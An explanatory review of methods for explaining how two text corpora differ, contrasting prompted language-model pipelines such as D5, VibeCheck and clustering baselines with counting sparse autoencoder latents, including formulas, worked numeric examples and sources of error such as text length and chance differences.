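# Explaining differences between text corpora with sparse autoencoder features

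## What does it mean to explain how two text corpora differ?

A text corpus is a collection of documents, and a document is any piece of text that an analyst treats as one unit, such as a film review, a speech or a chatbot's reply. Explaining how two corpora differ means stating in plain sentences which properties are more common in one corpus's documents than in the other's. A person can do this by reading samples from both, which works for a few dozen documents but is impractical for many thousands. Researchers now automate the comparison in two main ways. The first is to give a language model samples of the texts and ask it for the differences. The second is to run both corpora through a language model fitted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of separate components, and count which components are active in more documents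 of one corpus than of the other.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) formalized the task in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They take two distributions of text, D0 and D1, and search for a sentence, called a hypothesis, that is true more often of samples from D1 than of samples from D0. One example is "is longer in sentence length". For a hypothesis s and documents x1 and x0, they set h(x1, x0) = 1 if people would judge x1 to be "more s" than x0, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis's score is the average of h when x1 is drawn at random from D1 and x0 from D0. They call this score classification accuracy because it measures how well an analyst could use the hypothesis alone to tell which document came from which corpus.

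Suppose that 30% of the reviews in D1 complain about the price, against 10% in D0, and we draw one review from each. In 27% of draws (0.3 × 0.9) only the D1 review complains, and in 7% (0.7 × 0.1) only the D0 review does. In the remaining 66% both complain or neither does, so the hypothesis doesn't distinguish the two reviews. If these ties count as half, as in the approximate score that Zhong and colleagues compute, the hypothesis scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The gap between 27% and 7% is 20 points, the same as the gap between 30% and 10%, so an analyst loses nothing by reporting the simpler difference in shares. The hypothesis is a weak guide to any single review, since 70% of the reviews in D1 don't complain about the price, but it is still a true and possibly important description of how the corpora differ.

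The definition depends on human judgement, which Zhong and colleagues determine by a majority vote among crowdworkers. They concede that sentences, unlike numbers, have no canonical interpretation, and cite evidence that annotators from different backgrounds disagree about what counts as offensive. A pair of corpora also has no single right answer, since several hypotheses can hold at once. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare language-model outputs, found that its participants had no shared idea of what makes texts similar. One participant asked whether stories with many different plots would count as similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

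### Who needs such explanations

Developers want to know how a model's training data differs from the data it is later used on. Social scientists want to know how opinion has changed between two years, such as whether posts have become more optimistic about the pandemic. Zhong and colleagues also applied their system to research datasets and revealed problems with some of them. Several research groups had used a dataset named SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" half as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" half as quotes from film reviews, and the paper that introduced SUBJ confirms that the sentences were collected that way. In a spam dataset, the system found that spam messages had more hyperlinks. The team then took ten of its own research messages containing links and ran them through a classifier trained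 on that dataset. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but marked none as spam after the team removed the links.

Other users want to know how a change to a language model has affected its behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) compares a model's replies to the same prompts before and after a change, such as an attempt to make it forget some body of knowledge. This gives paired corpora, in which each document in one has a counterpart in the other. A fixed benchmark is a poor substitute because it measures only what its designers thought to test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and finds that the share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, a shift that nobody had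 documented.

### What word counts and embeddings leave out

Statisticians have many ways to detect that two datasets differ, but Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue in *What is different between these datasets?* that people need to understand what has changed before they can act sensibly. For text, the older tools each provide about half of what is needed to explain a difference.

Comparing word counts gives results that a person can read. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000, and showed that the results depend heavily on the formula used to rank words. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's puts very common words on top, with "to" as the most Democratic word and "the" as the most Republican. The usual fix is to delete function words, but that would also delete "her",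 which has obvious political content in this debate. Taking the ratio of the odds instead puts rare words on top. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4. Monroe and colleagues got much better lists by dividing each log odds ratio by its standard error, so that a word ranks high only if the data support the difference. The top Republican words were then about babies and the details of an abortion procedure, while the top Democratic words were about women and their right to choose.

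Even with a good list of words, the reader still has to work out the explanation. "Bankruptcy" was among the Democratic words because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to escape fines. Nobody could recover that from the word alone, and it looked like noise. Word counts treat every use of a word the same, whatever the sentence around it, and they miss properties such as sarcasm that no particular word carries.

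Dense embeddings take context into account. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Dense" means that nearly all the numbers are nonzero, and no single number has a readable meaning. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) introduced a well-known way to compare corpora with embeddings, designed to measure how close machine-written text comes to human text. The method embeds every text, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and records what share of each corpus falls into each cluster. It then compares the two sets of shares and returns one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the corpora match. A cluster with far more texts from one corpus gives a hint of how the two differ, but somebody would still have to read that cluster and describe it.

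Later work has improved these distance measures. Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, tested a range of them and found that recent ones were getting better at detecting differences in meaning, while classical ones reacted more to surface wording. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, show that MAUVE's value shifts with the number of texts and clusters, and that its standard form misses random words inserted near the start of a text. Their replacement represents each text by the whole cloud of internal states a model produces for it, and detects these insertions. SOL measures more reliably how far apart two corpora are, but it still gives only a distance and doesn't identify what separates them.

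### How a sparse autoencoder makes a model's activations readable

An SAE is meant to keep the context that embeddings capture while making the individual numbers readable. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. These depend on both the token and the text before it, so the same word has different activations in different sentences. Individually, these numbers mean little to a person.

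The SAE rewrites this list, x, as a much longer one, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a direction in activation space, and multiplying it by x measures how far the token's activations point that way. Adding b_enc shifts the result, and σ sets weak responses to zero. Each entry of a is a latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these columns, weighted by their latents' values, plus a constant b_dec.

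Training adjusts the matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the vector a sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of the objective, which minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that grows as more latents become active. Some designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Either way, the network has to describe each token with a few latents out of a very large number, and these latents tend to match concepts a person would recognise. This tendency is an empirical regularity. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but doesn't directly reward latents for being meaningful.

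The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. Jiang and colleagues use a dictionary of 65,536 latents, which the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A latent fires on a token when its value there is above zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the same criterion. Many SAEs set a response to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so firing usually takes more than a slight response. For a whole document, Jiang and colleagues take each latent's highest value on any token, so a latent counts as present in the document if it fires even once.

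Latents respond to different kinds of patterns. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes one that responds to the letters "gu" at the start of unrelated words, such as "guarana" and "Gucci", and another that always responds most strongly to the word "lively", whether the text is about music or a debate. A third responds most strongly to "forever", but the public catalogue Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The SAE outputs only numbers, so descriptions like this, called labels, must come from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues produce a label by showing a language model ten passages on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, and asking what the first ten have in common. A label can be broader than what the latent responds to, as the "forever" case suggests, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis that needs testing on new text.

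Interpretability researchers usually use an SAE to study the model whose activations it was trained on. When they compare corpora, they study the text instead, and the model is only an instrument, which Jiang and colleagues call the reader model. Its activations on a passage depend on the words, regardless of who or what wrote them, and carry information about topic, tone and syntax because predicting the next token requires it. One reader model can therefore process text it did not write, such as Senate speeches, film reviews, or the replies of a commercial chatbot whose own activations are unavailable. Passing both corpora through the same reader model also puts them on the same scale for each latent.

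An SAE can detect only properties for which its dictionary has a latent, and the dictionary reflects the SAE's training data, which for Jiang and colleagues was a large set of chatbot conversations. Even when a latent for a property exists, its failure to fire does not prove that the property is absent, because the concept may be spread over several latents, or a more specialised latent may fire in place of the general one in some cases.

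### Checking hypotheses with an LLM judge

Every hypothesis has to be checked, whatever its source. Jiang and colleagues use another language model, an LLM judge, so that the analyst doesn't have to read thousands of documents. The judge receives one hypothesis and one document, writes a few sentences of reasoning and answers yes or no. It is told to answer no when unsure. The verified difference is the share of yes answers in one corpus minus the share in the other. Kempf and colleagues, who work with paired corpora, show their judge a prompt and both models' replies, and ask which reply displays the property more strongly, if either does. They don't tell the judge which model the hypothesis is about, and they shuffle the order of the replies.

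The judge replaces the human vote in the original definition, but it makes mistakes. If its error rates are the same in both corpora, the verified difference shrinks but keeps its direction. Errors that are more common in one corpus are worse, because they can produce a difference where none exists. For example, a judge that tends to label any long reply "nuanced" would produce a false difference whenever one model writes longer replies. For tables in Gemini's replies, the judge found the hypothesis applicable to 11.4% of new prompts, which roughly matches what Kempf and colleagues got by searching for table syntax directly. Most interesting properties can't be checked by a direct search. Pope and colleagues therefore treat the judge's decisions as noisy measurements. They test each hypothesis on replies that weren't used to propose it, and correct for the number of hypotheses tested, since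 a few out of a hundred false hypotheses will look true by chance.

An analyst choosing between an SAE and a prompted language model will care about accuracy, subtlety and token usage. Accuracy is the extent to which the reported properties really are more common in the stated corpus, including in documents the method has not yet processed. Subtlety is the ability to find differences that are rare, slight or easy to miss when reading. Token usage is the number of tokens that language models must process to produce a list of hypotheses from two corpora.

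## How does a language model describe the differences when it is prompted to?

The simplest prompting method is to paste documents from both corpora into one prompt and ask a language model how the two groups differ. But a prompt holds a limited amount of text, and a difference between the pasted documents may not hold across the full corpora. Since 2022, researchers have worked on how to choose the documents, how to combine the model's answers from many prompts, and how to test those answers.

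### Proposing hypotheses from samples

The system that Zhong and colleagues built in 2022 proposes differences and tests them in separate steps. GPT-3 proposed the differences. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, so the team showed it five documents from each corpus. They then had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 tended to add a second claim about group 0 as a whole, which couldn't be tested on a single document, so the team blocked the word "group" and cut each answer off at the first comma or full stop.

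A sample of five documents can easily miss a real difference. If 30% of the reviews in a corpus complain about the price, a random five contain no such complaint about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). To get samples that show the differences more clearly, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which corpus a document came from. They then sampled from three pools (the 5% of documents the classifier was most confident about, the top 20%, and all documents), taking ten random sets from each and collecting two answers per set, for a total of 60 hypotheses. A second model, the verifier, judged each hypothesis on 400 random pairs of documents, seeing every pair in both orders. The method returned the five hypotheses with the best scores.

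Neither model had learned this task, so the team made training data for it. They wrote 302 hypotheses with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 write documents to fit each one, paid crowdworkers to remove the documents that didn't fit, and fine-tuned both models on the rest. They tested the system on 54 text classification datasets that came with human descriptions of the classes, and rated its answers against those descriptions without knowing which version of the system had produced them. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without fine-tuning or a verifier came close to the human description for 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, and fine-tuning the proposer as well raised it to 61%. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 76%.

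Corpora also differ in ways that are irrelevant to the user's question. Someone who compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about writing style doesn't need to know that one group argues for abortion more often. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2023) therefore adds the user's goal to the prompt. Its system, D5, also builds many prompts from different samples, so that the proposer sees more of each corpus. A fine-tuned judge then checks each hypothesis on individual documents, and a significance test removes hypotheses that don't clearly distinguish the corpora.

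D5 measured the effect of these steps on 300 artificial pairs of corpora. The two corpora in each pair differed in one way that mattered to the goal, such as topic, and in a more conspicuous way that didn't, such as language. With GPT-4 as proposer, D5 named the right difference in 27% of cases. This fell to 15% without the goal, and to 8% with the goal but without the judge. The scores reflect the models of 2023, but the goal and the judge each improved results with every proposer tested.

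Zhong and colleagues also collected 675 real problems containing 4.4 million texts, ranging from presidential speeches to rap lyrics. D5 produced 3,296 findings on these. Human checks were expensive, so the team picked 21 promising findings for crowdworkers to judge on texts that D5 hadn't used, and the crowdworkers confirmed 13. One was that reviews of Air Canada's budget airline mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The difference was 38 percentage points according to the automatic judge and 16 according to the crowdworkers. The automatic figure was also larger for the four other findings that the paper describes in detail. We can expect some exaggeration when the same scores are used to select a hypothesis and to measure it, which is a good reason to set aside some documents for measurement. D5 also repeated itself, reporting both that reviewers mention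 rude and unprofessional staff and that they mention rude and unhelpful staff.

### Comparing matched documents

A model that reads random samples has to separate the differences between the corpora from the variation within each one. This is much easier when the texts are paired. For example, when two chatbots answer the same prompt, their replies share a topic, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the chatbots.

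*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is built around such pairs. It defines a difference, or "vibe", as an axis with a description of each end, for example from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, together with both models' replies, and lists the axes on which the replies differ. After 20 prompts, the system keeps the axes that came up most often. Two cheaper models then judge which reply in each pair lies further along each axis. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops an axis if the two judges barely agree on it or if it hardly separates the models.

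The remaining axes feed a simple classifier that predicts which model wrote which reply. The pairs it gets wrong go back to GPT-4o with a request for axes not already on the list. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 69% of the time after one round, below the 72% it achieved with a fixed list of ten common axes. After three rounds it reached 80%. The discovered axes and the fixed list both predicted which reply users preferred with about 60% accuracy.

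Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had studied how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formal tone and longer answers. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and keeps strictly to the question where people digress. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o is poor at detecting weaknesses it shares with ChatGPT. They also warn that a second run on the same data can produce different axes.

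VibeCheck pairs responses to the same prompt, but a batch of five pairs can mix a coding question with a request for a poem. Pope and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a model may behave differently in different contexts. They group prompts by meaning, then show a language model 20 pairs from a single group and ask for one hypothesis. They test the hypothesis on other prompts from the same group, and separately on prompts from the other groups. The second test shows whether the difference is general or limited to one kind of request.

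### Summarising or clustering the differences

To compare their SAE with prompting methods, Jiang and colleagues adapted VibeCheck's discovery step into two baselines, LLM-S and LLM-C. Both first compare every pair in the corpora, whereas VibeCheck uses only 20 per round. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a prompt, the target model's reply and the reply of one or more other models. It then lists and briefly describes the properties that distinguish the target's reply from all the others. Across a thousand prompts, this can produce thousands of descriptions, and the two baselines differ in how they reduce them to a short list.

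Gemini, acting as LLM-S, first summarises the descriptions from 100 prompts at a time, since they may not all fit into one prompt. Each summary lists the main patterns, with an example or two and a rough frequency for each, such as "seen in 20% of examples". These frequencies are Gemini's estimates, since no step in the procedure counts anything. Gemini then merges the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. Each hypothesis has to make sense on its own, without naming either model, so that an LLM judge can later apply it to single replies.

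LLM-C clusters the descriptions by turning each one into an embedding and applying k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a preset number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre. Jiang and colleagues set the number to ten. Gemini then names each cluster from the five descriptions closest to its centre. The ten hypotheses are therefore based on only 50 of the thousands of descriptions produced in the first step.

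Some of LLM-C's hypotheses are contradictory or redundant. One hypothesis about LLaVA-1.6, a chatbot fine-tuned from an older one, Vicuna, was that its reply is either more complete than the other model's or significantly less helpful and more incomplete. The cluster evidently contained both positive and negative remarks about completeness, and the verified difference was only 1.5 points. In another comparison, two of the ten clusters produced nearly the same hypothesis, that the response gives a detailed step-by-step explanation before showing any code.

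### The improved clustering pipeline

Kempf and colleagues keep the pair-by-pair comparison but rebuild the steps after it. Their first change is to replace both models' names with one placeholder before embedding the remarks. Otherwise, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" could end up in different clusters, because the model's name affects the embedding. Remarks about verbosity can then form a single cluster. Kempf and colleagues separately record which model each remark was about, so they can still count how many remarks call each model more verbose.

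Kempf and colleagues next shorten the embeddings. Distances between points become less informative when each point consists of thousands of numbers, which makes clusters hard to find. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and they keep 128 of these. UMAP then reduces the 128 dimensions to 30 while trying to keep neighbouring points close together.

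They then replace k-means with HDBSCAN, which groups points that lie densely together. The analyst doesn't choose the number of clusters in advance, so the algorithm doesn't have to split a large pattern or merge two small ones to reach a set number. It can also leave isolated points out, whereas k-means assigns every point to a cluster. To name a cluster, they give Gemini its descriptions and ask for their common theme, stated precisely enough to test on new replies.

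Finally, Kempf and colleagues use the record of names to give each hypothesis a direction. If most remarks in a cluster were about model A, the hypothesis is that A shows the property more. They discard the cluster if the leading model accounts for less than 65% of the remarks. This filters out cases like LLM-C's hypothesis about completeness, where the remarks were split between the two models.

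The 65% rule favours properties that are rare in one corpus and several times rarer in the other over common properties whose frequency differs moderately. Suppose that the first step notes a property whenever exactly one of the two replies has it, and that the replies are otherwise independent. If 50% of A's replies and 40% of B's have the property, only A's reply has it for 30% of prompts (0.5 × 0.6) and only B's for 20% (0.5 × 0.4). The remarks split 60 to 40, so the rule discards a difference of ten percentage points. If the shares are 3% and 1%, the remarks split about 75 to 25, so the rule keeps a difference of two points.

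An LLM judge then checks each surviving hypothesis on the replies it came from, and later on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues found that, with these changes, prompting did about as well as an SAE on most of their measures.

### Where information is lost

Every prompting method compresses the corpora in stages, and a real difference can be lost at any stage. The first stage keeps only what a model mentions after reading a handful of documents. If a chatbot uses an ordinary phrase slightly more or less often, the change won't stand out in any single pair of documents, so the model may never list it.

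Summarizing in batches also loses patterns. If a pattern appears in 3% of prompts, LLM-S receives about three descriptions of it per batch of 100 prompts, among several hundred others. It could reasonably leave the pattern out of every batch summary, even though the pattern appears in 30 of every thousand prompts. Clustering avoids this particular problem because it groups similar descriptions from the whole collection before summarization.

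The wording of the final hypothesis can also hide a difference that the method has found. Jiang and colleagues ran LLM-S and LLM-C on the same replies from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model by OpenAI. LLM-C's hypothesis was that the model uses tables extensively to organise and compare information, and the verified difference was 34.6 points. LLM-S combined tables, numbered sections and clear headings into one hypothesis, and the difference fell to 7.7 points. This is probably because a judge looking for all three features will reject many replies that contain only a table, while other models also use headings and numbered sections. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the noise in their baselines to this kind of compression, since it is hard to describe a difference briefly and keep what is distinctive about it.

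The order of the documents also affects what the model finds. In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues looked for properties that occur together within one corpus. They hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones and asked a language model for notable correlations. They shuffled the texts and asked again ten times. The model found the hidden combinations in some orders and missed them in others, even with random sampling turned off. In a larger corpus, the model found the Croatian combination in one batch out of ten and texts that discussed baseball in slang in all ten, although each combination appeared in 1% of the texts. Whether the model finds a pattern seems to depend at least as much on how conspicuous the pattern is as on how common it is.

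An analyst can reduce some of these losses by running the method several times, shuffling the documents between runs, and pooling the hypotheses before testing them. Pooling produces many near-duplicates. To find them, Pope and colleagues have a judge score the same set of replies against each hypothesis. If two hypotheses get similar scores reply by reply, they probably describe the same property, and the team keeps one of them in its original wording. This avoids another round of summarising, which could make a precise hypothesis vague.

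### Corpora without pairs

VibeCheck, LLM-S, LLM-C and the pipeline of Kempf and colleagues all need paired corpora, which are easy to make with chatbots but rare elsewhere. For example, a Republican's speech has no Democratic counterpart on exactly the same topic, and last year's product reviews don't match this year's one to one.

Without pairs, an analyst can sample from each corpus, as D5 does, or put both corpora into one long prompt. Jiang and colleagues used one long prompt to ask GPT-5 for a sentence on the main difference, and it recovered known differences in genre and tone about as well as their SAE did. Each comparison in that experiment had one dominant difference, but real corpora usually differ in several ways at once, and the most obvious difference may be a side effect of how the documents were collected.

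*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from the US Congress. Mentions of national parks help predict a speaker's party, but only because some states have more public land than others. Pairing speeches would remove this effect if each speech had a counterpart from the same kind of state. Without such pairs, the closest substitute is to divide both corpora by a property they share, such as topic, period or region, and compare documents only within each group.

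Telling the model about the divisions isn't enough. Xu and colleagues built corpora from summaries of congressional bills with known differences in subject, and showed GPT-4.1 a sample of the texts. In some runs they also labelled each text with its broad topic. The labels gave no consistent improvement across sample sizes, even with a stronger reasoning model. Adjusting for the divisions statistically, using an SAE's output for every document, did work. For a prompting method, a comparable safeguard would be to write a separate prompt for each division, much as Pope and colleagues do with their groups of prompts. Very fine divisions leave too few documents to compare. A difference may also reverse from one division to the next, so researchers need to report the results separately before averaging them.

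### Long contexts and agents

Prompts can now hold far more than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, but letting a model read every document instead of a sample may not give a reliable comparison. To describe how corpora differ, the model has to understand each document and estimate how common a property is across many of them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks that require a model to classify many pieces of text in one prompt and then count or compare the results. The leading models of late 2025 struggled even at moderate prompt lengths.

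*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested two models on 174 tasks that required a decision based on a total or similar aggregate. When the models read all the records, they were right 28.7% and 43.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step helped one slightly and made the other worse. Accuracy improved when a separate procedure computed the aggregate and the models only had to interpret it. These were models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It still makes sense to leave the counting to ordinary code, which counts exactly at any length and with little compute.

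An agent, meaning a language model that can run searches and code over many steps, can divide the work this way by itself. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), researchers gave agents logs from earlier task attempts and classified the 816 actions the agents took over 24 runs. The agents used 184 actions to compute statistics over all the logs and 510 to inspect single attempts. They typically switched between the two five times per run, although their instructions did not require this procedure. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes an agent that notices an unexpected pattern in a corpus, proposes a cause and writes the next search query to test it.

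*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) applies the same idea to logs of AI agents in production. It embeds every step in the logs and sorts the steps into clusters, and a language model names each cluster after reading only a small sample from it. A coding agent can then query the database to compare, for example, how often each cluster occurs in two models' runs. The database covers every step, so these frequencies don't depend on which steps the language model read.

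It is less clear whether an agent finds more than a single well-chosen prompt does. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an agent look for systematic defects in 26.5 million Slovak web pages. It could compute statistics freely but read at most 300 documents per run. Over three runs it reported seven findings. A native speaker confirmed six of them by labelling samples without knowing where they came from. The largest was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the corpus. For comparison, Šuppa and colleagues chose 300 documents by a simple rule, such as low confidence that the text was Slovak, and showed the opening of each to the same model in a single prompt. The best rule led to four confirmed findings, compared with two or three for each agent run, at less than half the cost.

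Unlike the single prompt, the agent measured exactly how common each defect was, estimated how reliable its own search rule was, and left a query that anyone can rerun on a later version of the corpus. Running such a query on two corpora would directly give the difference in the share of matching documents, with no sampling error. But the agent's queries worked because the defects could be detected from web addresses, language scores and counts of listed swear words. An agent still needs an LLM judge for properties that can't be detected this way, such as excessive caution.

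## How does a sparse autoencoder find properties that are more common in one corpus?

The reader model processes every document, and the SAE shows which latents fire. For each latent, ordinary code counts the documents in each corpus where it fires and subtracts one count from the other. A language model then describes the latents with the largest differences, but it doesn't have to notice the differences itself or estimate how common each property is.

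### Counting and ranking

Jiang and colleagues first run each document, such as a chatbot's reply, through Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE then turns each token's layer-50 activations into 65,536 latent values, of which about 121 are above zero on average. A 300-token reply therefore gives a table with 300 rows and 65,536 columns, in which nearly every entry is zero.

The next step reduces this table to one row by keeping each latent's highest value on any token. If a_i(t) is the value of latent i on token t, the value for the whole document d is

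v_i(d) = max_t a_i(t)

The code then replaces each value with a yes or no. It sets b_i(d) = 1 if v_i(d) is above zero, meaning that the latent fired somewhere in the document, and b_i(d) = 0 otherwise. The share of documents in corpus C on which the latent fires is the average of these ones and zeros:

f_i(C) = (1/|C|) Σ b_i(d)

where the sum runs over the documents in C, and |C| is their number. For two corpora A and B, the frequency difference is

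Δ_i = f_i(A) − f_i(B)

A positive Δ_i means that latent i fires in a larger share of A's documents. The code computes Δ_i for every latent and sorts the results. Jiang and colleagues keep up to 200 latents with the highest differences above 0.03 (three percentage points), then have a language model relabel them. Kempf and colleagues rank by the absolute value of the difference, so their list includes properties more common in either corpus.

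Jiang and colleagues also compare one target corpus with several others, for example the replies of xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other models. In this case they subtract the highest share found in any of the other corpora:

Δ_i = f_i(target) − max_j f_i(other_j)

A positive value now means that the latent is more common in the target than in every other corpus. The formula doesn't show which latents are less common in the target than in every other corpus, because the value is negative whenever at least one other corpus has a higher share. To find those latents, an analyst would subtract the target's share from the lowest share among the others.

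The paper gives two definitions of when a latent counts as present in a document. The main text requires it to fire on more than one token, but the appendix requires only one. The formulas above follow the appendix, because a maximum can't show whether a latent fired once or many times. The stricter rule could miss many latents that respond to something that usually occurs once, such as a greeting at the start of a reply, but it would also ignore a latent that fires on a single token by accident.

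### A worked example

Suppose chatbots A, B and C each answer the same 1,000 prompts. The table gives invented counts of the replies on which each of three latents fires, and the resulting differences in percentage points.

| Label of the latent | A | B | C | A − B | A − max(B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table syntax | 380 | 120 | 310 | +26.0 | +7.0 |
| Offer of further help | 540 | 505 | 620 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
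| Sarcastic remark | 25 | 5 | 4 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

When we compare A with B alone, tables rank first and offers of help just pass the three-point threshold. Sarcasm falls below the threshold, although it is five times as common in A as in B. Adding C reduces the difference for tables, because they are nearly as common in C as in A. It also makes the difference for offers of help negative, even though they are more common in A than in B.

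The sarcasm appears in neither comparison, though it may be what a developer would most want to know about. Ranking latents by ratio would put sarcasm first, but ratios favour rare latents just as they favour rare words. For example, a latent that fires on two of A's replies and none of B's has an infinite ratio.

### What the counts leave out

Taking the maximum over tokens discards repetition, so a reply that apologises once and a reply that apologises in every paragraph both get a 1 for apologies. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the paper's two lead authors, who signed as Nick and Lily, explain that they wanted to measure the largest extent to which a property appears in a text. They add that another method would work better for telling a short text with one occurrence from a long text with many, and that they didn't test the alternatives thoroughly. The obvious alternative, averaging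 over tokens, understates properties that appear only briefly. If a latent fires on one token in 500, its average is 1/500 of its value on that token, so a single sarcastic remark in a long reply would almost disappear.

The maximum also discards order, so a reply that refuses and then helps can produce the same row as one that helps and then refuses. Some information about position can survive, because a latent may respond to position. When Kempf and colleagues compared a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with the original, their SAE method picked up patterns tied to the end of the text.

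Text length is a more serious problem. No part of the procedure measures it directly, so the results can omit an obvious difference. Kempf and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. This difference appeared in the results of their prompting method but not in those of their SAE method.

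Length can also distort the counts for other properties, because a longer document gives every latent more chances to fire. If 121 of 65,536 latents fire on a typical token, the average latent fires on about 0.18% of tokens. If such a latent fired at random, at the same rate in both models' replies, it would fire at least once in about 12% of 68-token replies and 60% of 496-token replies. That is a difference of 48 percentage points, although neither model uses the property more often per token. Real latents tend to fire several times in some documents and never in others, so the true distortion is probably smaller, but in the same direction. The method's representation of a document is therefore only partly isolated from features such as its length, although Nick and Lily describe it as isolated from them. One safeguard is to compare documents of similar length, or to cut them all to the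 same number of tokens.

Recording only whether each latent fired discards how strongly it fired, so a mildly ironic aside and a reply full of scorn count equally as sarcasm. This can hide a difference entirely when a property is nearly universal. If a politeness latent fires on 95% of replies from both chatbots, the counts are the same even if one chatbot is far more effusive. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses the same kind of count to analyse survey answers, and ignores strength because researchers don't yet understand well what it measures. Ignoring strength also prevents a few documents with extreme values from dominating the result.

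The procedure counts each latent separately, so it misses differences in how properties combine. Suppose that in both corpora 20% of documents are in Croatian and 20% contain emojis. The Croatian and emoji latents would each show no difference, even if emojis appear only in Croatian documents in one corpus and only in documents in other languages in the other corpus. Jiang and colleagues find such combinations within a corpus using a separate procedure that looks for pairs of latents that fire together.

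### Reading the prompt along with the reply

Jiang and colleagues give the reader model only the replies. Kempf and colleagues point out that a reply such as "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" Without the prompt, the reader model produces the same activations in both cases, so no latent can distinguish them. Kempf and colleagues therefore put the prompt before the reply, so the reply's activations also depend on the question. A latent for harmful advice can then fire on the harmless-looking words "do it".

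They still take the maximum over the reply's tokens only. Both models answer the same prompts, so if the maximum included the prompt's tokens, a latent that fires on a prompt would count as present for both models, whatever their replies contain. For example, suppose that a latent for violence fires on 40% of prompts, 50% of A's replies and 20% of B's, a difference of 30 points between the replies. With the prompts included, only the other 60% of prompts could show a difference. If firing on the prompt and on the reply were independent, the difference would shrink to 18 points (0.6 × 30). The reader model can still use the prompt to interpret the reply, even though the maximum leaves it out.

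### Differences that arise by chance

Two samples from the same source rarely give identical counts. If a latent fires on a share p of documents in both sources, and we draw n documents independently from each, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 documents per corpus and a latent that fires on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013. The threshold of 0.03 is then about 2.2 standard errors, and a latent with no real difference will exceed it in either direction about 2.5% of the time. That risk is small for one latent, but Jiang and colleagues have labels for 61,521. If 60,000 latents were all this common and none really differed, about 1,500 would pass the threshold by chance.

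This is an illustration, not an estimate of the paper's errors. A latent that fires on only 1% of documents varies much less, so the same threshold is nearly 7 standard errors and the latent almost never passes it by chance. Chance also rarely produces large differences. Even among 60,000 latents that fire on 10% of documents, the largest chance difference would usually be about 6 percentage points. A real difference of 20 points would still rank first, but chance differences could fill much of the lower part of a list of 200.

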